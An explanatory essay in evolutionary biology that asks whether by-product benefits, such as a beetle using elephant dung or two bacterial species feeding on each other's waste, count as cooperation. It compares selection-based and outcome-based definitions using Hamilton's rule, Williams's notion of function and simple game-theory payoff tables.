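# Whether by-product mutual benefit counts as cooperation

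## The dispute and the concepts it uses

Organisms often benefit from things that other organisms do for their own sake. Biologists call such a gain a by-product benefit, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the behaviour behind it counts as cooperation. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a review of the vocabulary that biologists apply to social behaviour, gives the example of an elephant that drops dung. The elephant gains by emptying itself of waste, and a dung beetle that comes along gains by using the dung. Many biologists use "cooperation" for any behaviour that benefits another individual, and in that sense the elephant is cooperating with the beetle, though it sounds strange to say so.

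Their second example is harder to classify because both sides benefit. Two species of bacteria live side by side, and each feeds on a waste product of the other. Each cell gets rid of its waste for the same sort of reason that the elephant does, and would presumably do so even if nothing were there to eat it. But an observer who saw only the result might well call the two species partners.

Under the outcome definition, a behaviour is cooperation if it benefits others, or achieves a joint benefit, whatever its history. Under the selection definition, which West and colleagues prefer, it is cooperation only if natural selection favoured it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. The bacteria cooperate only under the first definition. The two sides disagree about which behaviours should count as cooperation, though they agree about the biology of dung and bacterial waste.

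### Gains and losses

The individual that performs a behaviour is the actor, and another individual that the behaviour affects is the recipient. Biologists measure benefits and costs in fitness, which is the number of offspring an individual can be expected to produce over its lifetime. A meal or a safe night counts only to the extent that it changes that number. Biologists use this measure because of how natural selection works. Individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants whose bearers leave more offspring become more common over generations.

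In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviours by their effects on the fitness of the two parties. The scheme now looks like this:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

None of these words implies a motive, so a bacterium can be an altruist. They depend on a behaviour's total effect, which West and colleagues insist must be measured over the whole lifetime and in absolute terms. Help that reduces the actor's reproduction now but increases it by more later is therefore mutual benefit. To see why absolute terms matter, take an example with the same proportions as one that West and colleagues work through. Two neighbours would each leave 10 offspring, but one gives up 2 to produce something that adds 6, split equally between them. The producer ends with 11 and the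 neighbour with 13. Some authors call this "weakly altruistic" because the producer does worse than its neighbour. But the producer still does better than it would have without helping, so both parties gain on Hamilton's scheme.

Biologists long had no settled name for the case in the table where both parties gain. Some called it "cooperation", a third use of the word, which excludes altruism. West and colleagues object that this use clashes with phrases such as "cooperative breeding", where some animals help to raise the young of others and researchers are still working out whether the helpers gain or lose. Other biologists called it "mutualism", but ecologists mostly keep that word for relations between species, and it describes what each party does for the other. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit", which describes the effects of a single behaviour. The elephant's defecation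 therefore counts as mutual benefit even though the beetle does nothing for the elephant.

### Hamilton's rule

Altruism looks at first as if it should not exist, since a behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness ought to die out. Hamilton's answer was that relatives share genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the extra offspring of those who receive the help. *Ecology of Social Evolution*, a book on social behaviour, gives the condition in its usual form:

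rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the actor gives up by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises, and r is relatedness, a measure of how much more likely than average the recipient is to share the actor's genes. Between full siblings r is one half. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more, rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so selection favours the help. For a half-sibling r is a quarter, so rb is only 0.75 and selection works against the same act.

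Hamilton first defined r by shared ancestry. Birch and Okasha (2015) explain that his rule also applies when actor and recipient are genetically alike for other reasons, such as genes moving between microbes, though kinship is usually the reason. They also describe the vigorous rebuttals that followed when Martin Nowak and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the rule almost never holds.

For the by-product question, the rule has a simpler use as a way to tally costs and benefits. Dropping dung raises the elephant's own fitness, so the cost c is negative. The elephant and the beetle are not relatives in any sense that matters here, so r is zero and so is rb. The condition rb > c therefore holds whatever the value of b, even if no beetle ever turns up.

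West and colleagues also consider a variant of the bacterial example, in which one species came to release more waste because this fed the other species, which then released more of the waste that the first one eats. They would call that cooperation. Over its lifetime, a cell that releases more waste still gains overall, so c is negative again, and the behaviour belongs in the same corner of the table as the elephant's. But this time the actor's gain depends on the recipient having been fed. Total gains and losses don't distinguish the two cases, because they leave out how the actor gained.

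### Function and fortuitous benefit

The American biologist George C. Williams offered a way to draw the missing distinction. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he objected to the common habit of seeing an adaptation wherever an organism's activities bring some recognisable benefit, because a benefit can come about by chance.

Williams's example is a fox that walks to a hen house after heavy snow. The first trip is hard, but it leaves a furrow that makes later trips much easier, and the energy saved might even decide whether the fox survives. Williams thought the fox's paws were still clearly not a mechanism for making paths through snow. The legs and feet make sense as equipment for running and walking, and the idea that they are also designed to clear snow explains nothing more about them. Williams kept the word "function" for effects that selection had shaped a trait to produce,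 so the path is a fortuitous effect of the paws. Dispersal is a function of apples, but their contribution to the economy of Kalamazoo County is a fortuitous effect. Similarly, farmers value the guano of seabirds, but producing guano for farmers is not a function of a seabird's digestion.

On this view, the size of a benefit does not show whether producing it is a trait's function. The test is whether the mechanism serves the supposed function too precisely and economically for chance to be a good explanation. Williams relied on informal arguments of this kind and admitted that objective criteria would not be easy to write down.

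In Williams's example, the fox seeks out its old path on later trips, and he counted the senses and motivation that take it there as adaptations. A trait can thus be well adapted to exploit a by-product, or accidental effect. Dung beetles plausibly fit the same pattern, except that the by-product they exploit comes from a different animal.

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, found biologists using "adaptation" in two senses. For Williams, an adaptation was a feature that selection had built for its present role. For Walter Bock, in another widely cited analysis, it was any feature that now helps its bearer survive and reproduce. Gould and Vrba illustrated the difference with an example from Darwin. The open sutures in a young mammal's skull help it through birth, and may be indispensable for it. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, also have sutures,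 so Darwin inferred that sutures had not arisen to help with birth. They are therefore an adaptation by Bock's definition but not by Williams's. Gould and Vrba adopted Williams's definition and coined "exaptation" for useful features that arose for some other reason or for none.

Some of their colleagues preferred Bock's meaning for practical reasons. Experimenters can find out what a feature does for an organism today, but its history is harder, and sometimes impossible, to reconstruct. The two definitions of cooperation differ in much the same way. One is based on a behaviour's present effects and the other on why selection favoured it, so the same practical argument applies.

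### The name "by-product mutualism"

The fox benefits from an accidental effect of its own behaviour. Mary Jane West-Eberhard, a biologist who studied social wasps, applied a similar idea to neighbours in a 1975 paper about kin selection, the process by which traits spread through their benefits to relatives. Sridhar interviewed her about the paper in *Revisiting West-Eberhard 1975* (2019). She had written it because she thought discussions of kin selection put too much weight on relatedness. She still regarded the paper's treatment of the other half of Hamilton's rule, the ratio of benefit to cost, as its key idea. In the paper, she also named mutualism as one force that might have helped produce insect societies.

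Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace to this paper the idea that mutualism can rest on "ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours". They give the example of an animal that joins a flock to lower its risk of being eaten and also lowers the risk for the animals around it. They credit the name "by-product mutualism" to a 1983 paper by the biologist Jerram Brown, which West and colleagues list among those that use "cooperation" and "mutualism" interchangeably. If so, Brown's usage already made by-product mutualism a kind of cooperation, which is the point now in dispute.

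In *The Benefits of Mutualism*, Connor (1995) later defined a by-product benefit more precisely, as a benefit one organism gets incidentally from something that serves another, at no additional cost to the latter. Connor distinguished this from investment, where selection favours a costly act that benefits another organism. One kind of investment is pseudo-reciprocity, which is helping a partner in order to get more of its by-products.

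Connor also excluded pairs that benefit each other only by accident. A plant that leaks nutrients may happen to grow beside a thorny plant, which protects it and feeds on the nutrients. Connor would not call this mutualism unless at least one of them had a trait that looked modified for obtaining benefits from the other. The waste-eating bacteria would meet that standard if, say, one species had evolved to move towards the other. They would still fail the selection definition of cooperation, because that definition concerns the behaviour that provides benefits, while a trait for receiving them is enough to meet Connor's test.

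Usage still varies on whether the benefit has to go both ways. *Chapter 13 Web Topics*, an online textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, allows by-product mutualism to be one-sided, with one animal benefiting incidentally from another's efforts. The stricter sense requires each party to gain by-product benefits from the other, which includes the two bacteria but excludes the elephant and the beetle.

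### What depends on the definition

Textbooks teach both definitions. *Social Behavior and Sociality*, an Oxford University Press summary of a textbook chapter, counts a behaviour as cooperative when the recipient gains fitness from it. A 2012 textbook by Nicholas Davies, John Krebs and Stuart West, excerpted in Perlego's *Cooperation in Animals*, also requires that selection favoured the behaviour at least partly because of that gain. The elephant is cooperating under the first definition but not the second.

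The choice of definition affects what a biologist has to explain. West and colleagues describe the problem of cooperation as the question of why an individual should do something that appears costly to itself and benefits others. Pure by-products don't raise this question, because the elephant's own gain explains the dung without reference to the beetle. Under the outcome definition, some cases of cooperation are therefore easy to explain and others are hard, and a biologist has to separate them before it is worth asking why organisms cooperate. The selection definition already excludes the easy cases, since it counts a behaviour as cooperation only if the recipient's benefit helped it to spread or persist. The biologist then has to find out how that happened, whether through shared genes or through some return to the actor. The recipient's side of a by-product still needs explaining, but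 how beetles came to find dung, for example, is a question about foraging.

The choice of definition also affects how common cooperation appears to be. Under the outcome definition, every flock that dilutes the risk of attack is cooperative, and so is almost any organism whose waste something else eats. Under the selection definition, these cases count only if there is evidence that the effect on others helped to spread or maintain the behaviour. The difference could be large even among animals that plainly act together. Leimar and McNamara cite a review of animal societies which concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity (helping that is repaid by conditional help) is rare, and that mutualism, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion matter more. The more of that mutualism consists of by-products, the less of it counts as cooperation under the selection definition.

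The elephant is easy to exclude. Davies, Krebs and West say they added the clause about selection to rule out one-way by-products like this. That reason does not apply to the two bacteria, because each gets food from the other, so excluding them requires a further argument.

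## Cooperation defined by selection for the recipient's benefit

In their glossary, West and colleagues define cooperation as a behaviour that benefits another individual and "which is selected for because of its beneficial effect on the recipient". The elephant and the two bacteria meet the first condition but fail the second, so only the second can justify excluding the bacteria.

The first condition requires only that the behaviour raise the recipient's lifetime reproduction. The actor may gain or lose by it.

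The second depends on what "because" means in the definition. Biologists can explain an animal's behaviour by its mechanism or by its effect on fitness. West and colleagues illustrate both with Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which carry eggshells away from their nests. The mechanism is that a gull is more likely to remove an object that is white or egg-coloured, has frilly edges and weighs almost nothing. The effect on fitness is that predators such as herring gulls are less likely to find the brood once the shells have gone. The "because" in the definition refers to the effect on fitness, so an animal can cooperate without wishing to help, and such a wish would not be enough to make its behaviour cooperation.

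The behaviour also doesn't have to benefit the helper on every occasion. In experiments, people often help strangers they will never meet again. West and colleagues suggest that selection favoured human cooperation in settings where it generally benefited the helper, and that the mechanism it produced works imperfectly in unusual settings. If so, helping the stranger is still cooperation even when the helper gains nothing, because the definition depends on why the behaviour was selected.

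A behaviour meets the definition whether the recipient's gain favours it through shared genes or through a return to the actor. In some cooperatively breeding species, for example, members of larger groups survive better, so an animal that helps raise another's young may improve its own chances of survival.

### How much of the reason the benefit must be

West and colleagues add in their main text that the recipient's benefit need only be part of the reason for the behaviour. Their bacterial example shows why they need this qualification. Suppose a cell of species A releases ten units of waste an hour only to get rid of it. Species B eats A's waste, A eats B's, and neither is cooperating. Then a variant of A appears that releases twelve units. Releasing the extra two would by itself lower the variant's fitness, but B grows better and returns more food, so the variant spreads. Disposal explains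 ten of the twelve units, and feeding B explains the other two. If the benefit to B had to be the only reason, the variant's release of waste would still not count as cooperation.

West and colleagues class the new interaction as cooperation, but their definition applies to single behaviours, and only A's has changed through selection for its benefit to B. B releases more waste because it is eating more. Unless selection has also adjusted B's output for its effect on A, the definition strictly implies that A cooperates with B, while B still supplies a by-product.

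It is less clear how small a part the recipient's benefit can play in the selection for a behaviour. Suppose an animal builds a shelter that lets it raise two extra offspring and lets a full sibling nearby raise one. Hamilton's rule counts the sibling's gain as half an offspring, which is a fifth of the total of two and a half. Selection would have favoured the shelter even without the sibling's gain. Read literally, the definition still counts building it as cooperation, because the sibling's gain added to the selection for it. A stricter reading would require that gain to have changed what evolved, for instance by making the shelter bigger than the builder needs. West and colleagues don't choose between these readings, and their bacterial example satisfies both.

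The choice could matter a lot for microbes. West and Griffin (2024) explain in *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction to bacterial cooperation, that bacteria tend to grow beside genetically identical cells because each divides into copies of itself. Many by-products that help a neighbour therefore also help a relative, and on the literal reading they would count as cooperation.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Socio-evolutionary role of bacterial membrane vesicles in cooperation and competition*, apply the distinction to the tiny membrane-bound particles that bacteria release. When a cell sheds them to remove harmful material from its outer layers, they consider any help to neighbours closer to a by-product benefit than to dedicated cooperation. Other particles carry enzymes that the cell could still have used, such as ones that destroy antibiotics. Still others form when a cell bursts, and Li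 and Yang think kin selection explains these more naturally than any gain to the dying cell. They judge each case by what the producer loses. This loss is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to show that a trait was selected for helping neighbours. An enzyme that destroys antibiotics outside the cell also protects the cell that made it, so the producer might gain more than it loses even with no neighbours present.

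### All altruism, but only some mutual benefit

Every case of altruism passes the test. Altruism reduces the actor's number of offspring, so c is positive and rb > c can hold only if rb is positive too. The recipient's gain must therefore be part of the reason selection favoured the act. Mutual benefit need not depend on b, as in the example of the elephant's dung. Some mutually beneficial behaviours spread partly because the recipient gains, but others would have spread anyway, so biologists have to investigate each case.

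The result for altruism depends on a restriction in West and colleagues' version of Hamilton's table, which covers only behaviours that selection has favoured. Without that restriction, a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick would count as altruism but not as cooperation. The warbler loses and the cuckoo gains, but selection favoured feeding the young in the nest because they are usually the warbler's own, not because of any gain to the cuckoo.

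### Origin and maintenance

West and colleagues compare their definition of cooperation with a common definition of adaptation as a trait that raises fitness and that "arose historically as a result of natural selection for its current role". Gould and Vrba took a similar definition from Williams. The definition of cooperation differs by also counting selection that maintains a trait after it has arisen. Some biologists mark this difference with the word "aptation".

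Suppose species A at first released waste only to get rid of it, and a mutant later appeared that could break the waste down inside the cell for a little energy. The members of species B around the mutant would starve and give less food back. If selection removed the mutant for that reason, feeding B would have become part of why A releases waste. Under the textbook definition, the release would still not be an adaptation for feeding B, because it arose as disposal, but it would be cooperation under West and colleagues' definition.

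The reverse case is harder to judge. A might have evolved to release extra waste because this fed B, but now keep doing so only because the waste poisons a competitor. B still benefits, but its benefit no longer maintains the behaviour. West and colleagues say they consider the forces maintaining a trait "and not just" those behind its origin. This could mean that either past or present selection for B's benefit is enough for cooperation, or that only present selection counts. Their glossary uses the present tense, "is selected for", which favours the second reading. On that reading, A has stopped cooperating.

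They suspect that the difference between origin and maintenance seldom matters in practice, but they give an example from social insects where it clearly does. In eusocial species, such as honeybees, workers help raise the queen's offspring and mostly do not breed themselves. If a queen mates with several males, her offspring are less closely related to one another, which makes it harder for eusociality to evolve. But multiple mating can evolve in species that are already eusocial, so the workers' help can persist under different conditions from those in which it arose.

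Counting selection that maintains a behaviour also makes the definition easier to apply, since biologists can sometimes measure present selection even when they cannot trace the behaviour's origin. However, even recent selection is part of a behaviour's history, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch objects to defining behaviour by its history.

### Reasons for the second condition

West and colleagues' first reason is that a definition without this condition counts too many things as cooperation. The elephant is a good example, but calling it cooperation when two species of bacteria feed each other sounds much less odd.

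West and Griffin point out that the beetles' use of dung does not help explain how dung production evolved in elephants. The same is true of the exchange between bacteria A and B, which they describe as "eating each other's poo". The fact that each eats the other's waste does not explain why either releases it.

The two-way case needed this further argument. It should persuade anyone who wants the word "cooperation" to convey something about why a behaviour evolved. It is less persuasive for an ecologist who wants to know which species would suffer if another disappeared, because B depends on A's waste just as much regardless of why A releases it.

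Another reason for the condition is that it draws attention to the evolutionary puzzle of cooperation. In *SOCfinder*, which describes a program for finding the genes behind social behaviour in bacteria, Belcher, Dewar and colleagues (2023) say that the definition highlights the problem of cheats. Individuals that sacrifice something to help others can be exploited by those that take the help and sacrifice nothing. The two versions of the bacterial example differ in this respect. When A releases ten units for its own benefit, a cell that held back its waste would only harm itself. But if a cell releases ten units while its neighbours release twelve, it avoids the burden of releasing the extra two and may still eat some of the food that B returns.

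Cooperation under this definition is not always vulnerable to cheats. If the extra food went only to the cells that had released the extra waste, a cell would gain nothing by holding back. The extra release would still have evolved because it fed B, so the definition would count it as cooperation.

Researchers also disagree about which behaviour needs special explanation. Li and Yang write that cooperation needs none when the producer gains more than it spends. If they are right, the most important division is between altruism and everything else, and the selection definition draws its line in the wrong place for this purpose. West and colleagues think that mutual benefit can be just as hard to explain as altruism, and that a long-term gain to the actor can be harder to demonstrate than a gain through relatives. They have the stronger argument, at least for behaviour whose return arrives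 late or through another organism, because an overall gain to the actor does not explain how it gains or what stops others from taking the return without helping.

West and Griffin also say that biologists don't need to use the word "cooperation" for bacteria, but that sharing a term makes communication more precise and connects work on bacteria to the larger literature on other organisms. This is a good reason for biologists to agree on one definition, but it would apply equally well to a different definition if everyone used it.

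### Signals and cues

West and colleagues also draw a parallel with communication. In a 2003 book, John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A male frog's mating call is an example. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use to guide what it does next. The carbon dioxide in a sleeper's breath is only a cue for a mosquito, because exhaling did not evolve to attract mosquitoes.

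By-product benefits differ from cooperation in the way that cues differ from signals. In all four cases, one organism makes use of what another does, but only cooperation and signals were favoured by selection because of their effect on others. West and colleagues say that distinguishing cues from signals has been extremely useful and has allowed a clear overview of communication to develop. This is some evidence that biologists can learn something by classifying behaviour according to the selection behind it.

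The parallel with signals and cues is weaker evidence about the word "cooperation". Biologists can say that signals and cues both provide information while still separating the two. Someone who prefers the outcome definition could likewise use "cooperation" for everything that helps others, then divide it into by-products and help that selection favoured because it benefits the recipient. The parallel supports making this distinction, which both sides can accept, but doesn't settle whether "cooperation" should cover both kinds of help or only the second.

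The two definitions also differ in that a signal requires an evolved response in the receiver, while the recipient of cooperation need not have evolved anything. West and colleagues also report a caveat from the biologist Alan Grafen that the definition of a signal does not exclude acts that influence others through their material effects rather than the information they carry. Reciprocity could therefore count as signalling, because an animal's help changes what its partner does in return. West and colleagues added a condition about selection to their definition of cooperation mainly to narrow the category, but such a condition evidently does not guarantee that a category will be narrow enough, so the parallel with signals illustrates their definition better than it supports it.

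### Hard cases

West and colleagues admit that it may be difficult to determine whether some mutually beneficial behaviours are cooperation. They reply that this difficulty shows how important the question is. That is fair, but biologists still have to decide what to call these behaviours in the meantime.

West and colleagues discuss at greater length the separate problem of telling altruism from mutual benefit. Many bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which scavenge iron that both the producer and neighbouring cells can use. Whether the producer gains or loses overall depends on how much of the benefit returns to it and how much goes to relatives. West and colleagues suggest describing who bears the costs and who receives the benefits, without working out the net effect on the actor. They add that biologists have successfully predicted how selection for shared products should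 vary with the environment without settling whether making them is altruistic or mutually beneficial. But siderophore production could count as cooperation either way, so the success of those predictions is less reassuring when the doubt is whether the help is a by-product.

The program that Belcher and colleagues built shows how biologists handle that doubt in practice. It lists a gene as cooperative if, for example, the gene's protein probably leaves the cell, or its function resembles one that biologists already regard as cooperative. The researchers give examples of how these indirect signs can mislead. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes protein fibres on the outside of the cell that bind a siderophore, which lets the cell keep some of the siderophore for private use. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* makes sugary polymers that are cooperative when cells live together in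 a film but selfish when the cells slide across a surface.

Genetic variation offers more direct evidence about selection. West, Dewar and colleagues explain the reasoning in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation* (2026). If a gene affects only the cell that carries it, selection acts on its full effect. If part of the benefit goes to neighbours, and some of them lack the gene, selection on it is weaker. Harmful mutations are then more likely to persist and useful ones less likely to take over, so the gene should vary more within the species. Studies of *P. aeruginosa* and *B. subtilis* found more variation in genes for cooperative traits than in genes for private ones. Belcher and colleagues found the same pattern in the genes their program picked out, but not in those that earlier programs had identified.

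This method comes closer to the second condition than observing that neighbours benefit. If selection favours a gene because it benefits the cell carrying it, the gene should vary like a private gene, even if its by-products feed the neighbours. But extra variation can have other causes, such as cells using a gene only in some conditions. A lack of extra variation could mean either that the trait is private or that all the neighbours are clones. The method detects help that spreads through relatives, so it would not identify a bacterium that feeds another species to get more food back, the example West and colleagues used to explain their definition.

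### Changes in the wording

The same research group has restated the definition several times, and the part about selection has varied.

| Year | Source | What selection must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | West and colleagues, glossary | The behaviour "is selected for because of its beneficial effect" |
| 2023 | Belcher and colleagues, on behaviour | "selectively favoured at least partially because of that benefit" |
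| 2023 | Belcher and colleagues, on genes | "evolved at least partially because of this benefit" |
| 2024 | West and Griffin | "favoured by natural selection at least partially because of that benefit" |
| 2026 | West, Dewar and colleagues | "evolved at least partially because of this benefit" |

The clearest change is that "at least partially" has moved from the explanation into the definition. This makes the meaning of the 2007 definition explicit, though the abstract of the 2026 paper leaves the phrase out again.

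The change from "is selected" to "has evolved" could matter more. A trait that arose as a by-product and now persists because it helps a partner is selected for that help, but a reader might hesitate to say it evolved for that reason. The group probably intends no difference, since Belcher and colleagues use both forms within a few paragraphs and the 2026 paper cites the 2007 one as the source of its definition. But none of the later versions repeats the explanation that selection maintaining a trait counts, so a reader who sees only the 2026 wording could easily think the definition is about why a trait first arose.

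Other biologists treat this definition as one of many. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, for example, also gives a definition on which two or more individuals cooperate by acting to achieve a shared goal. The bacteria that eat each other's waste fail the selection definition, but whether they meet the shared-goal definition depends on what it means for microbes to share a goal.

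## Cooperation defined by its outcome

Biologists who define cooperation by its results don't have to settle why a bacterium releases its waste. They still have to decide which results count, and they disagree enough that some of their definitions count the elephant's case as cooperation and others don't.

### Three versions of the definition

The broadest version, used in the Oxford University Press summary, counts any behaviour that benefits a recipient as cooperative. Bshary and Bergmüller, biologists at the University of Neuchâtel, similarly define "helping" as behaviour that increases another individual's direct fitness (the part that comes from its own reproduction). The elephant therefore cooperates with the beetle. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, imagines the dung landing on an ants' nest and blocking the entrance. The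 same act would then be cooperative towards the beetles but not towards the ants.

Requejo-Martínez goes further, requiring only that an act leave the recipient no worse off. One strategy is more cooperative than another if partners do better when they meet the first than when they meet the second, so an animal that ignores its neighbours is cooperative compared with one that robs them.

Other biologists require both parties to benefit. In 2007 Bergmüller and colleagues proposed using "cooperative behaviour" for an act that raises another individual's fitness, and keeping "cooperation" for an interaction that brings net benefits to everyone involved. Brosnan and Bshary's 2010 definition of cooperation is similar, and says the partners gain "due to the interaction". The elephant's defecation benefits both animals, but the elephant gains nothing from the beetle's visit, so it doesn't cooperate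 by their definition. It would cooperate only on a looser reading, where both parties must gain from the behaviour but need not gain from each other. The two bacteria cooperate on either reading, because each eats what the other releases.

In a 1997 book that Requejo-Martínez quotes, Lee Dugatkin, an American biologist who studies animal cooperation, described cooperation as an outcome that is in some sense good for the members of a group and that takes collective action to achieve. The elephant clearly doesn't meet this definition, since it drops its dung alone. The bacteria are harder to classify, because the two-way exchange requires both species, yet each does only what it would do by itself.

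Dugatkin also pointed out that "to cooperate" has two common uses. A group cooperates when it achieves the joint result, while an individual cooperates when it does its part, even if the others don't and the group fails. A lion that charges a buffalo while its companions hang back has cooperated only in the individual sense. Requejo-Martínez complains that West and colleagues mix the two uses, because they define "cooperation" as something a single individual does.

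### By-products as one of three routes

Anyone who defines cooperation by its outcome still has to explain how that outcome comes about. Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *The evolution of cooperation*, start from Darwin's observation that natural selection could not favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another. They sort previously unconnected explanations for why cooperation is nevertheless common, both within and between species, into three routes. In directed reciprocation, an individual helps partners that give something in return. In cooperation through shared genes, it helps relatives. In by-product benefits, the actor's own gain is enough, so the partner need not reciprocate or be related.

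This grouping explains how two species can benefit each other even though they are not kin. It also suggests where cheating is more likely, since an animal may gain by not returning a favour but rarely gains by withholding a by-product.

The same outcome can also arise in different ways. Connor notes that grooming may depend on kinship in one species and on reciprocity in another, and argues that biologists should therefore classify mutualisms by how the benefits pass between the parties. His list includes benefits that one party takes from the other, as a parasite or predator does. Such an interaction can become a mutualism if the victim receives by-products worth more than its losses. An outcome definition can include such a case, since it requires only that both parties end up better off.

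The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. Michael Mesterton-Gibbons, a mathematician at Florida State University, asked whether animals cooperate because they keep track of favours or because what is best for each is also best for all. He noted that biologists had proposed many examples of reciprocity but proved hardly any, and that without a model to separate the two, almost every example could equally be mutualism. He and Dugatkin also called pseudo-reciprocity "an unnecessary complication", whereas Connor treats it as a distinct kind of investment. This disagreement matters little if cooperation is defined by its outcome. It matters more under West and colleagues' definition, which counts investment in a partner's by-products as cooperation but not the by-products themselves.

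### By-product mutualism as a game

Game theory can express the difference between a by-product and a costly favour compactly. Two animals each choose to act, for instance by chasing prey, or to abstain. Each number below is one animal's payoff, in units of fitness.

| What the animal and its partner do | By-product mutualism | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 4 | 3 |
| The animal abstains, its partner acts | 3 | 5 |
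| The animal acts alone | 2 | 0 |
| Neither acts | 1 | 1 |

In the by-product column, an animal gets 4 by acting and 3 by abstaining if its partner acts. If the partner abstains, it gets 2 by acting and 1 by abstaining. So acting is best whatever the partner does. Game theorists call any game with this order of payoffs a harmony game, and Requejo-Martínez says that such a game poses no dilemma for the evolution of cooperation.

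The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by incriminating the other, whatever the other does. Yet both would get shorter sentences if they both kept quiet than if they incriminated each other. In the table, an animal that abstains gets 5 instead of 3 if its partner acts, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner abstains. Two animals that follow their own interest therefore both abstain and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both acted.

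The same reasoning applies over generations. Suppose a share x of a large population acts, and animals meet in random pairs. In the by-product game, the average payoff is 4x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 2x, for those that act and 1 + 2x for those that abstain. The actors always average one unit more, so they spread through the whole population, whatever their initial share. In the prisoner's dilemma, the actors average 3x and the abstainers 1 + 4x, so the actors disappear. Experimenters have tested captive blue jays with both kinds of payoffs.

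Each payoff in the by-product column is 1, plus 1 if the animal itself acts, plus 2 if its partner acts. The 2 is the by-product benefit. Even if it were zero, an animal would gain one unit more by acting than by abstaining, which is why West and colleagues would not call acting cooperation. But when both animals act, each gets 4 instead of the 1 it would get if neither did, and that is enough for a biologist who defines cooperation by its outcome.

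### The common-enemy hypothesis

According to the common-enemy hypothesis, harsh surroundings make it in each animal's own interest to act jointly. De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, traces the idea to Peter Kropotkin, whose 1902 book *Mutual Aid* argued that the struggle against harsh natural conditions favours animals that help one another. For example, if two animals share a territory and intruders rarely come, one defender may be enough, and the other loses little by staying out. If intruders come often, the territory may well fall unless both defend it, and the one that stayed out loses its home too.

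In the prisoner's dilemma above, an animal that abstains while its partner acts gets 5. If harsher conditions cut that payoff to 2, the animal does better to act as well, which gives it 3. In *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) call this the boomerang effect, because an animal that abstains hurts itself.

De Jaegher and Hoyer also found an opposite effect, which they call the sucker effect. In a harsh environment, a lone defender may achieve almost nothing. If the payoff for acting alone in the by-product game falls from 2 to 0.5, an animal whose partner abstains does better to abstain too and get 1.

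Both changes produce a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and otherwise do better to chase rabbits. Each animal does best by acting if its partner acts and abstaining if its partner abstains. Actors do better than abstainers only when they make up more than half of the population in the altered prisoner's dilemma, or more than a third in the altered by-product game. Harsh conditions can therefore allow joint action to persist where it would have died out, but the first few animals to try it still do worse than abstainers. Harsh conditions can also keep a population abstaining when acting would have spread easily in milder ones.

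De Jaegher and Hoyer found both effects in each of two models. In the first, individuals produce a public good, which their neighbours can also use. Conditions are harsher in this model when a second contributor adds more than the first, as when two predators hunt prey too large for one. The second model concerns defence, and conditions are harsher when there are more random attacks.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much an animal sacrifices by acting. For two animals that are much alike, De Jaegher's 2019 analysis predicts that harsher conditions encourage joint action when the sacrifice is large, because neither animal would act in mild conditions. When the sacrifice is small, harsher conditions should discourage joint action, because both animals already act in mild conditions.

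The prediction reverses when the partners differ greatly, for instance because one gets far more out of the territory. In mild conditions, the stronger animal may then defend alone while the weaker one benefits without helping. More attacks can lead the stronger animal to give up as well if defence is demanding, or lead the weaker one to join in if it is not.

In nature the enemy may also adapt. De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, modelled an attacker that sets the number of attacks. The common-enemy hypothesis then held only when the second defender's effort added little to the first's. These results come from models, and field data could still show that one effect dominates in practice. But the models undercut the simple version of the hypothesis, so a biologist who finds animals acting together in a harsh place can't assume that the harshness explains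 it.

### The case for defining cooperation by outcome

Most of the case is practical. A biologist who watches wolves bring down an elk can see that they hunted together long before anyone knows what selection favoured. In *Cooperation built the Tower of Babel*, Taborsky (2007) wants to keep "cooperation" as an everyday descriptive word meaning roughly "acting together", so that biologists can use it before they have measured any effect on fitness. Other words, such as mutualism and altruism, would describe the effects. Taborsky's example is a three-year-old who helps with the dishes. Her help probably does nothing for her parents' fitness, so it would not be cooperation under the definitions Taborsky was criticising, which seems absurd.

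This argument is good, but it supports only some outcome definitions. Taborsky was arguing against both Bergmüller and colleagues and West and colleagues, and any definition that requires a gain in fitness has the same trouble with the dishes. Lifetime fitness is also hard to measure. Dugatkin's definition comes closest to what Taborsky wanted, along with one by Brosnan and de Waal that Taborsky quotes with some sympathy. In theirs, individuals voluntarily act together and bring about, or could bring about, a beneficial result they could not have reached alone. The word "voluntarily" makes this definition awkward to apply to bacteria.

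The practical argument is strongest for joint hunting. Each lion may be hunting for its own meal, and under the selection definition its part in the hunt is cooperation only if the other lions' gains helped the behaviour to evolve or persist. Most people would call the hunt cooperative without that evidence. It is also cooperative under Dugatkin's definition, provided that the lions catch something they could not have caught alone.

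Taborsky doubts that such a hunt is by-product mutualism, because each lion adjusts its movements to the others. He considers the term useless for two reasons. One is that evolution depends on the total loss of fitness from an act, and a lion may use less energy on a chase when another joins in, even after the effort of coordinating. That is true, but biologists can't tell from the total whether a companion's gain contributed to the behaviour's evolution. His other reason is harder to answer. To show that a benefit is purely a by-product, biologists have to establish that the partner's presence doesn't change what the actor does or how much energy it uses, and this is extremely difficult in the wild. It should be easier with microbes, which biologists can grow in a flask with or without the partner.

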